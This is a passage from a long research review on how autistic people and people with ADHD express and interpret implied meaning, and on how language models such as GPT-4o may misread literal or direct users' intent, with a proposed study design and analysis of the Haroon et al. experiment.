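Neither being autistic nor having more autistic traits helped to predict the students' choices. But all of them were at university, 14 of the 26 autistic students had diagnosed themselves, and a follow-up analysis gave only weak evidence that the groups did not differ. Experiments with children have had similar results. Frost and colleagues report that in *Understanding indirect requests for information in high-functioning autism*, autistic children aged 9 to 12 responded to hints such as "I don't remember the color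 of the grass" as well as other children did, despite scoring lower on theory-of-mind tests. However, *Making beds and dying of boredom literally*, by Ponciano, Vicente and colleagues, lists conflicting findings on both scalar implicatures and indirect requests.

The students in Frost and colleagues' experiment had to choose one of two interpretations. A 2021 study in *Autism Research* (abstract in Behaviorist Book Club's *Autism & Developmental*) found that autistic people were much more likely to avoid interpreting implied meanings when the task let them. They also chose a different interpretation from other people more often, and the researchers concluded that autistic people tend to prefer explicit communication. The two results are compatible, since someone may be able to interpret a hint when they have to but still prefer explicit communication.

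An experiment by Paul and Cohen (1985) roughly parallels the question about the deleted paragraph. The experimenter wanted autistic adults to colour part of a drawing blue, and hinted at this by asking "Why colour this house red?" Participants sometimes missed the hint, though they followed plainer ones such as "It needs blue". The results don't establish that autistic people in general interpret and ask "why" questions only literally, because these participants had a mental age of four to seven, according to Frost and colleagues, and Deliens and colleagues point out that neurotypical adults find the same sentences hard.

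### Irony, metaphor and general language ability

Deliens and colleagues' autistic participants had much more trouble with irony than with requests. In short videos, one person offered another something, such as a red T-shirt, and the second person replied, "Yes, you know how much I like red clothes!" Participants had to click on the object that the second person really wanted. Autistic and non-autistic participants did equally well when the reply was sincere. When it was ironic, the odds of a correct answer were less than half as high for autistic participants. Learning the second person's tastes beforehand helped both groups, but tone of voice and facial expression made no significant difference to either.

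Deliens and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much a listener has to consider the speaker's beliefs. Listeners can usually tell from their own view of the situation whether "Can you move the circle?" is a request. To recognise irony, they have to realise that the speaker doesn't believe the statement and expects them to know this. Otherwise the statement looks like a mistake or a lie. Frost and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation easily, because understanding the car story requires considering what the friend knows about the heater, and the autistic students did so. Perhaps the difficulty begins only with beliefs about other people's beliefs, or perhaps these students were better at reasoning about beliefs than most autistic people.

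In *Making Sense of the Word and the World*, Kalandadze (2019) reports a meta-analysis of 41 studies of figurative language, which includes metaphor and irony. On average, autistic participants scored 0.57 standard deviations below non-autistic participants. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, more than a quarter of autistic people would score above the non-autistic average. The gap was wider for metaphor (0.72) than for irony and sarcasm (0.48). Kalandadze had not expected this and suspects it reflects how researchers tested metaphor. Gaps tend to be widest when participants have to explain a metaphor in their own words, which also tests how well they can put an explanation together.

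General language ability accounts for much of the gap. In studies that matched groups on language ability, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Kalandadze and colleagues also gave a multiple-choice metaphor test to 28 autistic young people aged 10 to 16 and 31 non-autistic peers. The autistic group scored 0.66 standard deviations lower, but the difference fell to 0.32 when the researchers controlled for vocabulary and grammar. This remaining difference was not significant, though a study of 59 people could easily miss a real difference of that size.

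Two disputes about metaphor comprehension remain. O'Shea et al. (2024) cite two meta-analyses that found gaps of 0.63 and 0.76 between autistic and non-autistic people, though both caution that the underlying studies vary widely. The analysis with the larger gap included only studies that had matched the groups on age and verbal ability or intelligence, so matching doesn't always remove the gap. One possible reason is that researchers often match on vocabulary or verbal IQ alone, which Kalandadze warns can hide other language difficulties. The other dispute is over Norbury's (2005) finding that knowledge of word meanings predicted how well children understood metaphors. According to *Metaphor Comprehension in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, critics replied that Norbury's test of word meanings itself contained figurative language, which would make the finding partly circular.

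Language difficulties are common even among autistic adults who speak fluently. de Marchena and colleagues found that 46% of those with enough language to answer questions about themselves screened positive for developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty with learning and using language. Others have overcome such difficulties through effort. One autistic person they quote had memorised so many idioms that they could "instantly translate them". The scoping review *Opening New Worlds of Meaning* found that autistic children and adolescents can learn figurative language with suitable teaching. An autistic user may therefore use idioms and irony freely, miss them, or understand them with effort.

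### What autistic people say and write

Much less research covers the language autistic people produce, and most of it is about speech. Geurts and colleagues report one fairly robust finding, that autistic speakers may use fewer referring expressions such as pronouns, and don't always consider what the listener knows when choosing them. This can make their speech hard to follow, although autistic people generally understand other people's pronouns well. The equivalent in a prompt might be "change the second version" when two things in the conversation fit that description.

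de Marchena and colleagues describe autistic adults' language as sometimes unconventional but precise and creative, and suggest that a preference for literal meaning is an advantage in technical and legal writing. They also say that autistic adults are less likely to follow neurotypical conventions. The polite clarifying question that a non-autistic listener takes as a challenge is their clearest example, and it concerns what a speaker intends, which few of the experiments do.

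It is harder to establish whether autistic people write more directly. English speakers often choose indirect requests because these sound more polite, so a person who sees less point in indirectness would presumably write "Shorten this" where someone else writes "Could you maybe shorten this a bit?" In MacKay and Shaw (2005), autistic children recognised "These crisps look lovely" as a request as often as other children did, but often could not explain why the speaker had hinted instead of asking. They may see less point in indirectness, but it is only a guess that such children grow up to write more bluntly.

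People also often describe autistic adults' writing as formal and very detailed, with few softening phrases such as "if you don't mind". This may be accurate, but only a few studies, such as a comparison of autistic and general Reddit posts, have examined adults' everyday writing. Findings on speech may not apply to writing, because a person who is typing has time to plan and reread, and doesn't have to interpret a face and a voice at the same time, which one autistic contributor quoted by de Marchena and colleagues calls "much more tiring".

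Speaking style varied widely in the conversations Williams and colleagues recorded. Several autistic speakers talked for more than a minute at a time, and some changed topic abruptly. But a non-autistic stranger opened one conversation with a turn of just over two minutes, and one autistic woman mostly took short turns. Another autistic woman often stumbled and restarted with a friend and with a non-autistic stranger, but spoke concisely with an autistic stranger. If people's style depends this much on who is listening, recordings of human conversation are a poor guide to how people write to a language model.

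### ADHD

The diagnostic criteria for ADHD include talking excessively, interrupting, answering before a question is complete and having trouble organising tasks, but none of the criteria is about understanding implied meaning. Research on pragmatic language in ADHD mostly deals with children's speech. The difficulties it describes include interrupting, changing topic suddenly, giving too much or too little background, and telling stories that are hard to follow because the events are poorly organised. These seem to be mainly problems of planning and timing speech. Very little research looks at what adults with ADHD write.

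Some of these habits could show up in typed prompts. A user absorbed in a task may write "it's still doing it" without saying what "it" is, and one who changes topic suddenly may put several unrelated requests in one message. Interruptions are less likely to carry over, because an assistant normally waits for the whole message, though a user might send a correction while the answer is still appearing. Typing also gives people a chance to put their points in order, so adults' prompts may be less disorganised than children's spoken stories suggest, but an impulsive writer may send a prompt without rereading it. All of this is guesswork until someone compares prompts written by people with and without ADHD.

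The autism experiments can't fill the gap in evidence about ADHD. Ten of Frost and colleagues' 26 autistic students also reported an ADHD diagnosis, but the researchers did not analyse those ten separately. Deliens and colleagues repeated their analyses without the four autistic participants who also had ADHD, and the results did not change. This supports their findings on autism, but does not show how people who have only ADHD use or interpret language.

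### Deficit or mismatch

The results on "some" and on indirect requests count strongly against the idea that autistic people have trouble with implied meaning in general. They would have such trouble if they lacked a theory of mind, as the traditional deficit account holds, and if listeners needed one to work out what a speaker intends. A narrower version of this explanation is still possible, in which the trouble arises only when a listener has to keep track of beliefs about beliefs, as with irony.

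Geurts and colleagues propose that difficulties with executive functions, the skills people use to control attention and suppress a first response, could also explain some of the errors. For example, autistic readers sometimes pronounce "lead" as in "dog lead" in a sentence about scrap metal. Geurts and colleagues think these readers may understand the sentence but fail to suppress the more common pronunciation. In the strawberry example, the inference from "some" to "not all" might be similarly hard to suppress. Errors in understanding irony may need a different explanation, because Deliens and colleagues' autistic participants did as well as the neurotypical ones on tests of executive function.

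Williams and colleagues instead blame assumptions that either person wrongly thinks the other shares. They use monotropism, a theory by three autistic scholars, to explain why different things stand out to autistic and non-autistic people. The theory holds that autistic people tend to focus intensely on a few interests at a time and notice less outside them. A speaker who focuses this way might give every detail of what they're focused on and leave out background that a listener needs. In *How autistic and non-autistic people can understand each other better*, an article for general readers, Williams (2024) advises neurotypical people not to assume common ground with an autistic person, much as they wouldn't with someone from another culture.

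This reframing explains some things better than the deficit account does. A clarifying question seems rude only when the listener assumes a motive the speaker didn't have, which a deficit in the speaker's understanding of irony or metaphor would not explain. The reframing also fits the case of the woman who became fluent with an autistic stranger. But the study gives the theory limited support. Misunderstandings were so rare that the researchers analysed differences in flow and rapport instead, and they knew who was autistic when they judged those differences. Mismatched relevance also doesn't explain why vocabulary and grammar account for so much of the gap in understanding metaphor.

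The irony experiment cannot distinguish between the two accounts. Actors performed the remarks from a script, and the researchers decided which answers were correct. Autistic participants would do worse on such a test if they had trouble with irony, or if the scripted irony relied on cues and assumptions that mainly neurotypical people share. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test both groups on ironic remarks made by autistic and non-autistic speakers. The Ghent experiment did something similar, but asked viewers to infer people's private thoughts, and found no advantage for viewers of the same neurotype as the person they watched.

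Both accounts may be partly right, since a person can find irony hard and also be misread by others. Most of the evidence for a deficit concerns autistic people as listeners, so it bears mainly on whether they will understand an assistant's answers. But when a user writes a message, the model is the listener, so Williams and colleagues' warning about assuming common ground applies to the model.

### Four sample messages

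The messages below are invented examples of the styles described above, and none of them shows that its writer is autistic or has ADHD. Many neurotypical people write like this, especially to software, and many autistic people and people with ADHD do not. Even if autistic users were twice as likely as others to write in a certain style, only about 1 in 16 of the users who write that way would be autistic. This assumes that 1 in 31 users is autistic, the rate that Shaw and colleagues found among American 8-year-olds.

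- **"The total in row 14 is wrong."** The user may be reporting an error and want it corrected, with no annoyance at all. They may be annoyed and expect an apology. Or they may want to know how the error came about, in case other rows have it too.
- **"Can you read handwriting?"** This may be a real question about what the assistant can do, perhaps from someone deciding whether to scan a box of letters. It may also be a request to transcribe a picture that the user is about to send or thinks they have already sent.
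- **"I need a name for a folder. It has 212 letters from my aunt, written between 1987 and 1994. Nine have water damage. I scanned them all at 600 dpi."** The user may want the name to reflect these details, or may have included them only to be thorough. The mention of water damage could also be an indirect request for advice on preserving the letters.
- **"ok good. also the other one, make it shorter. do penguins have knees"** "The other one" could be an earlier draft or another section of the same draft. The question about penguins may belong to the text the user is working on, or it may have just occurred to them.

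## What would count as a systematic misreading by a model

An assistant can fail the person who wrote "The total in row 14 is wrong" without misunderstanding the message at all. Research on language models and autistic people often puts several kinds of failure together under the name of bias. They are easier to tell apart with one user in mind:

- The user wants to know how the error arose, and the assistant only corrects the total. It has assigned the wrong goal.
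- The user is reporting the error without any annoyance, and the assistant apologises at length for causing so much frustration. It has assigned the wrong attitude, as it would if it took the message as rude or sarcastic.
- The user wants the total corrected and the assistant corrects it, but less carefully than for someone who wrote "Sorry, I think row 14 might be off". It has given worse help for the same request.
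- The user mentioned being autistic earlier, and the assistant adds tips on staying calm when plans change. It has applied a stereotype to a disclosed diagnosis.
- The user asks for a spelling check before sending the sentence to a colleague, and the assistant calls it tactless. It has judged the style to be faulty.

A model misreads intent only when it attributes to the user a goal or attitude they don't have. It can also give worse help, apply a stereotype or criticise the user's style while correctly inferring what they want. Those failures may do more harm, but they need different remedies, and evidence of one kind of failure is not evidence of another.

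Only some of the published findings are misreadings in this sense. In *Beyond Keywords* (2025), models frequently labelled "autie" and "aspie" as ableist (prejudiced against disabled people), even when writers used the words to describe themselves. The models misread these writers' attitude by attributing prejudice to them. The cautious advice that users receive after disclosing autism, the subject of *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), is a stereotype, and a model can give it even when it has understood the question. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, found that a detector of AI-written text flagged posts from autism forums slightly more often than posts from general ones. The detector flagged the posts for their style, without inferring what the writers wanted.

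One experiment can also mix questions of style and attitude. In *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication*, Haroon, Haroon and colleagues (2025) showed OpenAI's GPT-4o short dialogues and asked it which speaker, if any, needed to improve their communication, which is a question about style. In its explanations, GPT-4o sometimes called a literal reply sarcastic or deliberately evasive, which appears to misread the speaker's attitude. But GPT-4o had written the dialogues itself, with revisions by autistic reviewers, so there was no real speaker whose attitude it could misread.

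### When a misreading is systematic

A model's misreadings are systematic when it misreads a larger share of one group's requests than of another's, even though both groups' requests are equally clear to people who share the writer's style. A handful of misread messages proves little, because every reader makes mistakes.

Half of this definition is standard in fairness research. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, introduced the term "disparate mistreatment" for a classifier that makes mistakes at different rates for different social groups. They were writing about systems that make decisions about people, and their definition requires only a gap in error rates.

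The condition about clarity is needed because some gaps in error rates between groups come from the messages rather than the model. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a model's errors into three parts. Noise is the error that remains even when the model makes the best possible guess from the information it has. Bias is the error that occurs when the model's usual guess differs from the best one. Variance is the error that comes from the particular examples the model learned from. They show mathematically that if one group's messages contain more noise, no model can have equal error rates for both groups unless it is given more information or deliberately made less accurate for one of them.

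Chen and colleagues also warn that noise is hard to estimate when the input is complex, as text is. A practical substitute is to check whether readers who share the writer's style can tell what the writer wants. If they can, the information must be in the message.

Comparing a model with autistic observers helps show whether its errors are systematic misreadings. In the photographs of faces that Cheang and colleagues describe, autistic observers recognised autistic people's expressions as poorly as non-autistic observers did, so a model that failed on those photographs would not be misreading anyone systematically.

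Sharing a style is not quite the same as sharing a neurotype, however. In the Ghent experiment, autistic viewers had no advantage in guessing autistic people's thoughts, and the same might be true of typed requests. If autistic readers often misread autistic writers' requests, relying on their judgments would make those requests look unclear and excuse too many of the model's errors. It would be safer to count a request as clear if any group of human readers can reliably interpret it.

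### The deleted paragraph in numbers

The question "Why did you delete that paragraph?" shows how such a gap can arise. The numbers below are invented, because nobody has measured how often people mean one thing or the other by it.

Suppose that 95% of users belong to a group in which 80% of those who send this message mean "put it back" and the rest want to know the reason. The other 5% of users belong to a group in which only 20% mean "put it back". If both groups send the message equally often, the chance that a random sender wants the paragraph back is

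0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77.

A model given only this sentence that picks the most likely reading will therefore restore the paragraph every time. It will misread 20% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller one, for an overall error rate of 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 23%.

This meets the definition. A reader who knew the habits of the writer's group could guess right 80% of the time in either group, so the messages are equally clear, but the model is wrong four times as often with the smaller group. Other rules would have these error rates:

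| What the model does | Larger group | Smaller group | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always restores the paragraph | 20% | 80% | 23% |
| Always explains the cut | 80% | 20% | 77% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Restores for the larger group, explains for the smaller | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If the model doesn't know which group a user belongs to, no rule makes fewer errors overall than always restoring. The model can therefore fail most members of the smaller group without being hostile to them or unskilled, since it has the statistics exactly right. A developer who watched only the average would have little reason to look further, because taking the group into account cuts the smaller group's errors from 80% to 20% but lowers the overall rate by just three percentage points.

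Equal error rates are not enough to aim for, since the coin achieves them by misreading half of the users in each group. In this example, the two groups' accuracies add up to 100% under any rule that ignores the group, so the model can't be right more than half the time for both. A somewhat larger minority wouldn't help either, because restoring the paragraph remains the most likely reading until the second group makes up half of all users.

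Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, give a more extreme case, in which a feature predicts the right answer for everyone in the majority and the wrong answer for everyone in the minority. The most accurate simple classifier that ignores group membership then gets every majority case right and every minority case wrong. They propose training a separate classifier for each group, but note that membership may be hard to establish and that treating groups differently is illegal for some purposes. An assistant seldom knows a user's neurotype, and many users don't know it themselves. Even in the last row of the table, the model misreads the fifth of the smaller group who did want their paragraph back, because it treats them as typical of their group.

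One could object that the model in the first row treats everybody alike. It satisfies all the users who want the paragraph back and fails all those who want a reason, whichever group they belong to. It therefore meets "equalized odds", a common fairness standard described by Chen and colleagues, which compares people from different groups for whom the same answer is correct. Of the 23 users in every hundred whom it misreads, 19 are also in the larger group, because that group is so big.

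Both points are right, and they are a good reason not to describe misreading as a problem only minorities have. But a member of the smaller group can expect to be misread four times out of five, compared with once in five for a member of the larger group. Milton described a similar asymmetry, in which a breakdown is unusual for one person and routine for the other. Equalized odds does not capture this difference, so the definition counts errors over all of a group's requests.

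In *User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models* (2024), Bodonhelyi, Yang and colleagues had two models sort real users' prompts into 24 kinds of intent. GPT-4 Turbo was right 89.6% of the time and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.3%, but the older model often did better on the less common intents, though some of these were too rare in the data for a reliable comparison. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites research in which models predicted the majority's preferences well but mispredicted those of minority raters. That research concerns preferences rather than intent, but in both cases a good average can hide errors about a minority.

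A real assistant has much more to go on than this example includes. The rest of the conversation may show what the user wants, and the assistant can ask, or restore the paragraph and also give the reason. A more capable model may pick up clues that a weaker one misses, but no model can get its error rate below 23% if it sees only the one sentence.

### Hard cases

Some messages are too ambiguous for any reader to interpret reliably. If a user writes "also the other one, make it shorter" and there are three other ones, even a person who writes the same way wouldn't know which one the user meant. If ADHD users sent more messages like this, which is only a guess, a model would make more mistakes with them. Those mistakes would not meet the definition of a systematic misreading, because the higher error rate would come from noise. The users would still get worse service, and the model would need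 more information to fix that, not a different default.

Whether a message is noisy depends on what the reader can see. Someone who has read the previous ten messages may know at once which "other one" the user means. If a model has those messages and still guesses wrong, noise in the message no longer explains the error. A fair comparison therefore has to give human readers and the model the same text.

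A different difficulty arises when users don't yet know what they want. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and distinguished three kinds of gap in what a user specifies. The user who wants a name for a folder of 212 letters could have any of them:

- Any sensible name would do. Ram and colleagues call this intent "underconstrained".
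- The user has a particular kind of name in mind, perhaps one with the dates in it, and hasn't said so. This intent is "underexpressed".
- The user has no name in mind but would reject some suggestions and accept others, and would form a preference by looking at them. This intent is "indeterminate".

A model can misread an underexpressed intent in the ordinary way. If the intent is underconstrained, any reasonable name is correct. If the intent is indeterminate, there is nothing yet for the name to match, so a name the user dislikes is not a misreading. The model could still misread the user by treating an open question as settled, for example by renaming the folder when the user wanted to see some options. Ram and colleagues found that current systems almost never distinguish tentative preferences from firm commitments.

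People's own accounts of what they meant can also be unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback sometimes choose an answer without having any underlying preference. Similarly, a user asked what they meant by a message may invent a purpose on the spot. A researcher who accepted that purpose as the correct answer would then blame the model for missing an intention the user never had.

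Finally, a user may dislike an answer even when the model has understood them. Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, write that neurodivergent users, such as autistic people and people with ADHD, often find answers dense, indirect and reliant on inference. An answer with all these faults can still address the right question. Bodonhelyi and colleagues also found a difference between understanding and satisfaction. They rewrote each prompt to spell out its intent. In cases where the model had recognised that intent correctly, users still tended to prefer the answer to their original prompt.

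A model's tone is evidence of a misreading when it depends on a wrong assumption about the user. If the model apologizes for "the frustration this has caused" and the user isn't frustrated, it has attributed the wrong attitude to them. If a user has asked for blunt answers and gets gentle ones, the model has missed part of the user's goal. A general dislike of the assistant's cheerfulness isn't evidence of either error.

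### A test that would answer the question

The test would start with requests that people send to an assistant for their own purposes. The writers would be in four groups: autistic people, people with ADHD, people with both, and neurotypical people.

Each writer would state what they wanted and what mood they were in right after sending the message, before seeing a reply, because a plausible reply could change what they say they meant. They would also need the option of saying they hadn't decided. Their statement would count as the correct reading of the message, much as the filmed people's own reports did in the Ghent experiment.

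Without such statements, researchers can measure only whether outsiders agree with each other. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators inferred users' intent in 1,275 prompts from the prompts alone. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But annotators could agree perfectly because they all shared the same wrong assumption. If they all took "Why did you delete that paragraph?" as a complaint when the user was just curious, they would count the correct reading as an error.

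The groups should match in education, and their requests in topic and length, since a difference in any of these could produce a gap by itself. In Chambers and Kelley's study, the posts from autism forums were shorter, and the detector flagged short posts more often. When they cut every post to 300 words, the difference remained, at 1.7% of posts against 1.2%. In a study of intent, though, if autistic writers give more detail because that is how they write, comparing only messages of equal length removes part of the style being studied. Researchers would do best to report the results both with and without matching.

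Several current models would answer the messages without being told the writer's diagnosis. Human readers of each neurotype would read the same messages and write down what they thought the person wanted. Judges who didn't know who wrote what would compare each answer or guess with the writer's statement, scoring goal and attitude separately. They should judge what the models do as well as how they describe the intent, because on the difficult prompts in *Paved with True Intents*, asking a model to state the intent did not reliably recover the user's goal.

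The human readers would make it possible to interpret a gap, or the lack of one. For autistic and neurotypical writers, the main outcomes would be these:

| Model's errors | Human readers' errors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More with autistic writers | Autistic readers do equally well with both groups of writers | Systematic misreading |
| More with autistic writers | All readers make more errors with autistic writers | The requests are less clear, at least without more context |
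| Equal for both groups | Neurotypical readers make more errors with autistic writers | The model avoids a mistake that people make |
| Equal for both groups | All readers do equally well with both groups | No misreading gap, though autistic writers may have reworded their requests first |

If neurotypical readers showed the same gap as the model in the first row, that would suggest the model had learned the majority's habits of interpretation. Researchers could ask writers whether they had reworded a message to avoid being misunderstood.

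If a model misread 10% of neurotypical writers' requests and 15% of autistic writers', a study would need roughly 700 independent requests from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if some people contributed several requests, because requests from the same person are not fully independent.

### The closest existing studies

No published study appears to have all of these features. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest in design. It used 729 social media posts from 123 people, who chose from 28 labels to say what emotions each of their posts expressed. Five models and six human readers then labelled the same posts. Three of the readers matched the post's author in age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these.

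Li and colleagues scored models and readers on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the author's emotions and penalises adding others (the F1 score, averaged over the labels). The models scored 0.40, higher than both readers similar to the author (0.32) and dissimilar readers (0.28). Similar readers' advantage over dissimilar ones was small but statistically significant. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference. Many of the posts that readers got most wrong had wording that seemed emotional, but their authors had labelled them "neutral". Some of those labels may have been careless, but the same mismatch would appear if readers had attributed the wrong attitude to the author.

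The study did not record neurotype. Social media posts also usually contain no request, so they can't show whether a reader would miss the writer's goal. Li and colleagues had too few people in each demographic group to analyse how particular traits affected accuracy. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones.

Bodonhelyi and colleagues studied requests to an assistant by having 211 people each continue ten supplied conversations. A model labelled the intent behind each prompt, and the participants then confirmed the label or chose another. Both models tested were poor at recognising when someone wanted support with learning, which is an error about the user's goal. But participants saw the model's label before giving their own, and may have accepted one that was only roughly right. The labels also cover broad purposes such as "explanatory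 inquiries", so they don't show whether a model mistook a curious user for an angry one. The researchers did not compare the models with human readers or record participants' neurotype.

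## How models read direct and literal speech, in tests and in users' reports

Developers have good reason to want models that infer implied meaning, because an assistant that never noticed a hint would be tiresome to use. But a model that has become good at finding hints may also read them into literal statements. If a user writes "The total in row 14 is wrong" and means only that, the model serves them best by taking the sentence literally.

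### Implied meaning in general

The usual complaint used to be that models were too literal. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) repeats it, citing earlier work for the claim that many models "often default to literal interpretations when meaning depends on context". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, likewise puts models' scores on implied meaning well below people's, but it relies on a 2024 study, and models have improved a great deal since then.

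Small models still have trouble with some kinds of implied meaning. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), small Llama and Qwen models interpreted indirect speech correctly 76% to 80% of the time, but irony only 40% to 64% of the time. A prompt based on Grice's theory raised accuracy on irony by 15 to 23 percentage points for three of the models.

By mid-2026, even a fairly small model could nearly match people on at least one test. *PragReST* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B scored 85.80 on the PragMega benchmark after extra training in pragmatic reasoning. People score 86.37 on the same questions.

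These tests usually count an answer as correct if it matches what most people would take the speaker to mean. A model can therefore score very well and still misread someone who doesn't talk like most people. The remaining errors also matter more than the average score, because some kinds of error mainly affect users who speak directly.

*DRInQ* (2026) is a benchmark of questions that may carry an implied comment, and it compares models' interpretations with the consensus of human annotators. Models repeatedly gave too much weight to an isolated negative detail and chose a harsher interpretation than the annotators did. They also accepted interpretations that were possible but required assumptions people don't usually make. In one item, a parent looks sheepish while repeating a request. A model attributed the expression to regret over an earlier decision, while the annotators saw only the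 awkwardness of having to ask again.

A model that makes these errors is likely to interpret "Why did you delete that paragraph?" as a complaint. The benchmark may understate the problem for users who ask such questions out of curiosity, because the human consensus may also be too harsh.

*The LALA Benchmark* (October 2026) found that models often gave a familiar interpretation without attending closely to the wording. In one item, a speaker says they have a ton of backstory to give, and the other person replies, "Drop the lore man." This could mean "share it" or "leave it out". Google's Gemini mentioned that "drop" had another meaning but dismissed it. The models did better with the implicit structure of conversations than with questions like this one, where the difficulty is deciding which readings the words allow.

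These results suggest that the typical error has shifted from missing the implied meaning to settling too soon on the conventional one. This conclusion is tentative because it compares different models on different tests. If it is right, progress has been better for users who hint than for users who don't, because newer models can mistake literal statements for sarcasm, an error a strictly literal model would not make.

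A model may also interpret a remark correctly when someone asks about it and still reply badly. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) found that many models were much more accurate at judging whether language suited its context than at producing language that did. An assistant might recognise, if asked, that the question about the paragraph could be innocent, and apologise anyway. Experiments in which a model judges other people's conversations are therefore only indirect evidence of how it would reply to a user.

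### GPT-4o's verdicts on literal and blunt replies

The main experiment on literal and blunt speech is one of these judging tasks. Haroon and colleagues had GPT-4o write 300 two-line dialogues, which an autistic co-author and two autistic advisers revised. The second speaker in each dialogue is direct or literal, a style the researchers describe as common among autistic people.

A hundred of the dialogues involve indirect requests. In one, somebody asks "Did you check if there are any tickets left?" and the other person answers "Yes, I checked", without saying whether there are any. Another hundred involve figurative speech. In one of these, a person says "His words cut like a knife" and the other asks whether anyone is bleeding. In the remaining hundred, the second speaker may seem rude. For example, one person is thinking of taking up photography, and the other replies, "Your painting phase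 didn't last. Don't get your hopes up."

Haroon and colleagues then gave GPT-4o each finished dialogue separately and told it to act as a communication expert and decide "which person, if any, needs to improve their communication". It could choose the first speaker, the second, both or neither, and had to explain its choice. They repeated this with three longer versions of the prompt. One added the sentence "One of the two speakers is autistic." Another added "Take a neurodiversity-informed stance", which asks the model to treat differences between neurotypes as normal variation. The third added both sentences.

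The table gives the share of dialogues in which GPT-4o decided that the second speaker alone should improve.

| Added to the prompt | Indirect requests | Figurative speech | Bluntness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 76% | 77% |
| One speaker is autistic | 46% | 44% | 70% |
| Neurodiversity-informed stance | 37% | 9% | 60% |
| Both sentences | 12% | 1% | 53% |

Nearly all the other verdicts were "neither". GPT-4o almost never picked the first speaker alone, and in the dialogues about indirect requests it did so at most 2% of the time under any prompt. Most differences between prompts were statistically significant, but for bluntness, mentioning autism without asking for a neurodiversity-informed stance made no significant difference.

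The criticisms of the second speaker in GPT-4o's explanations were about style. In the dialogues about indirect requests, the explanations sometimes described a reply as "technically correct" but unhelpful. They attributed the problem to the vagueness of the first speaker's question only twice.

In some explanations about figurative speech, GPT-4o described literal replies as "purposeful deflection", or wrote that the speaker was "choosing to ignore" the figure of speech or "intentionally joking". A person who asks whether anyone is bleeding because they want to know has none of these motives. Haroon and colleagues intended the reply to be sincere, and if it was, GPT-4o misread the speaker's attitude.

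The same misreading could also lead to a kinder verdict. When one speaker said "She has a sharp tongue" and the other asked whether she should be careful not to cut herself, GPT-4o took the question for witty wordplay and decided that neither speaker needed to improve. The percentages in the table therefore measure criticism, not misreadings. Some "neither" verdicts depended on a misreading, and many verdicts against the second speaker did not. Haroon and colleagues analysed at least a quarter of the explanations for each combination of situation and prompt. They report that GPT-4o assigned such motives "at times" but give no count.

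When the prompt mentioned autism, GPT-4o often guessed from the literal replies that the second speaker was autistic, but still recommended that this speaker change. Occasionally it suggested instead that the first speaker might be autistic and would then need a more detailed or gentler reply. It also cited the request for a neurodiversity-informed stance as a reason to fault the literal speaker, writing that neurodiversity-informed communication "emphasizes clarity and completeness". In one explanation about bluntness, it wrote that mentioning autism "doesn't change the need for Speaker 2 to communicate more considerately".

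### How much the verdicts show

The prompt probably led to more criticism, because an expert asked which person needs to improve will tend to name someone, even when "neither" is an option. Asking the model only what each speaker meant might have produced a more charitable answer.

The prompt also makes the drop in criticism hard to interpret, because "Take a neurodiversity-informed stance" makes the expected judgment almost explicit to anyone who knows the word "neurodiversity". The fall from 76% to 1% for figurative speech shows that GPT-4o could produce a more accepting judgment on request, but not that it better understood what the literal speaker meant. However, GPT-4o still criticised the blunt speaker in 53% of dialogues with both sentences in the prompt, so it was not simply giving whatever answer the prompt suggested.

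Part of that remaining 53% may be fair criticism. Many people would be hurt to hear "Don't get your hopes up" about a new hobby, and there is no reason to think autistic people would mind it less. GPT-4o also distinguished between kinds of directness. It accepted a reply to a beach invitation that said the speaker didn't enjoy sand and the ocean, but it objected when someone who hoped to learn chess was told that the game is slow and that most people lose interest fast. Haroon and colleagues explain this as greater tolerance when the subject concerns both speakers. It could also be described as the difference between stating a preference and discouraging someone, a distinction that plenty of direct people would also make.

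The literal replies may also exaggerate how literal autistic people are. Autistic adults recognised requests and hints well in experiments by Deliens and colleagues and by Frost and colleagues, so most would presumably mention the tickets. The autistic reviewers evidently found the dialogues recognisable, but three people are too few to show how common such replies are, and Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that autistic people vary widely in how they express themselves.

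The test also did not compare the model with human readers. Most people, including autistic people, might take the question about the sharp tongue as a joke. An autistic adult who asked it might well be joking, and two lines of text are seldom enough to tell.

Finally, the experiment used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is far behind current models, and none of the dialogues was a user's own request. The closest equivalent in a chat would be an assistant that asks "Do you know which rows are wrong?" and gets the answer "Yes." A model that took this for evasion might become defensive or coax the user, when it only needed to ask which rows. The experiment gives a reason to look for such responses, but it doesn't measure how often they happen.

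The one-sidedness of the verdicts is harder to explain away. A person who asks whether someone checked for tickets, but wants to know how many are left, has contributed to the confusion, since either speaker could have prevented it. GPT-4o could answer that both were to blame but hardly ever did, which suggests that it treated implying a meaning as normal and working it out as the listener's job.

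### Autistic characters in simulations

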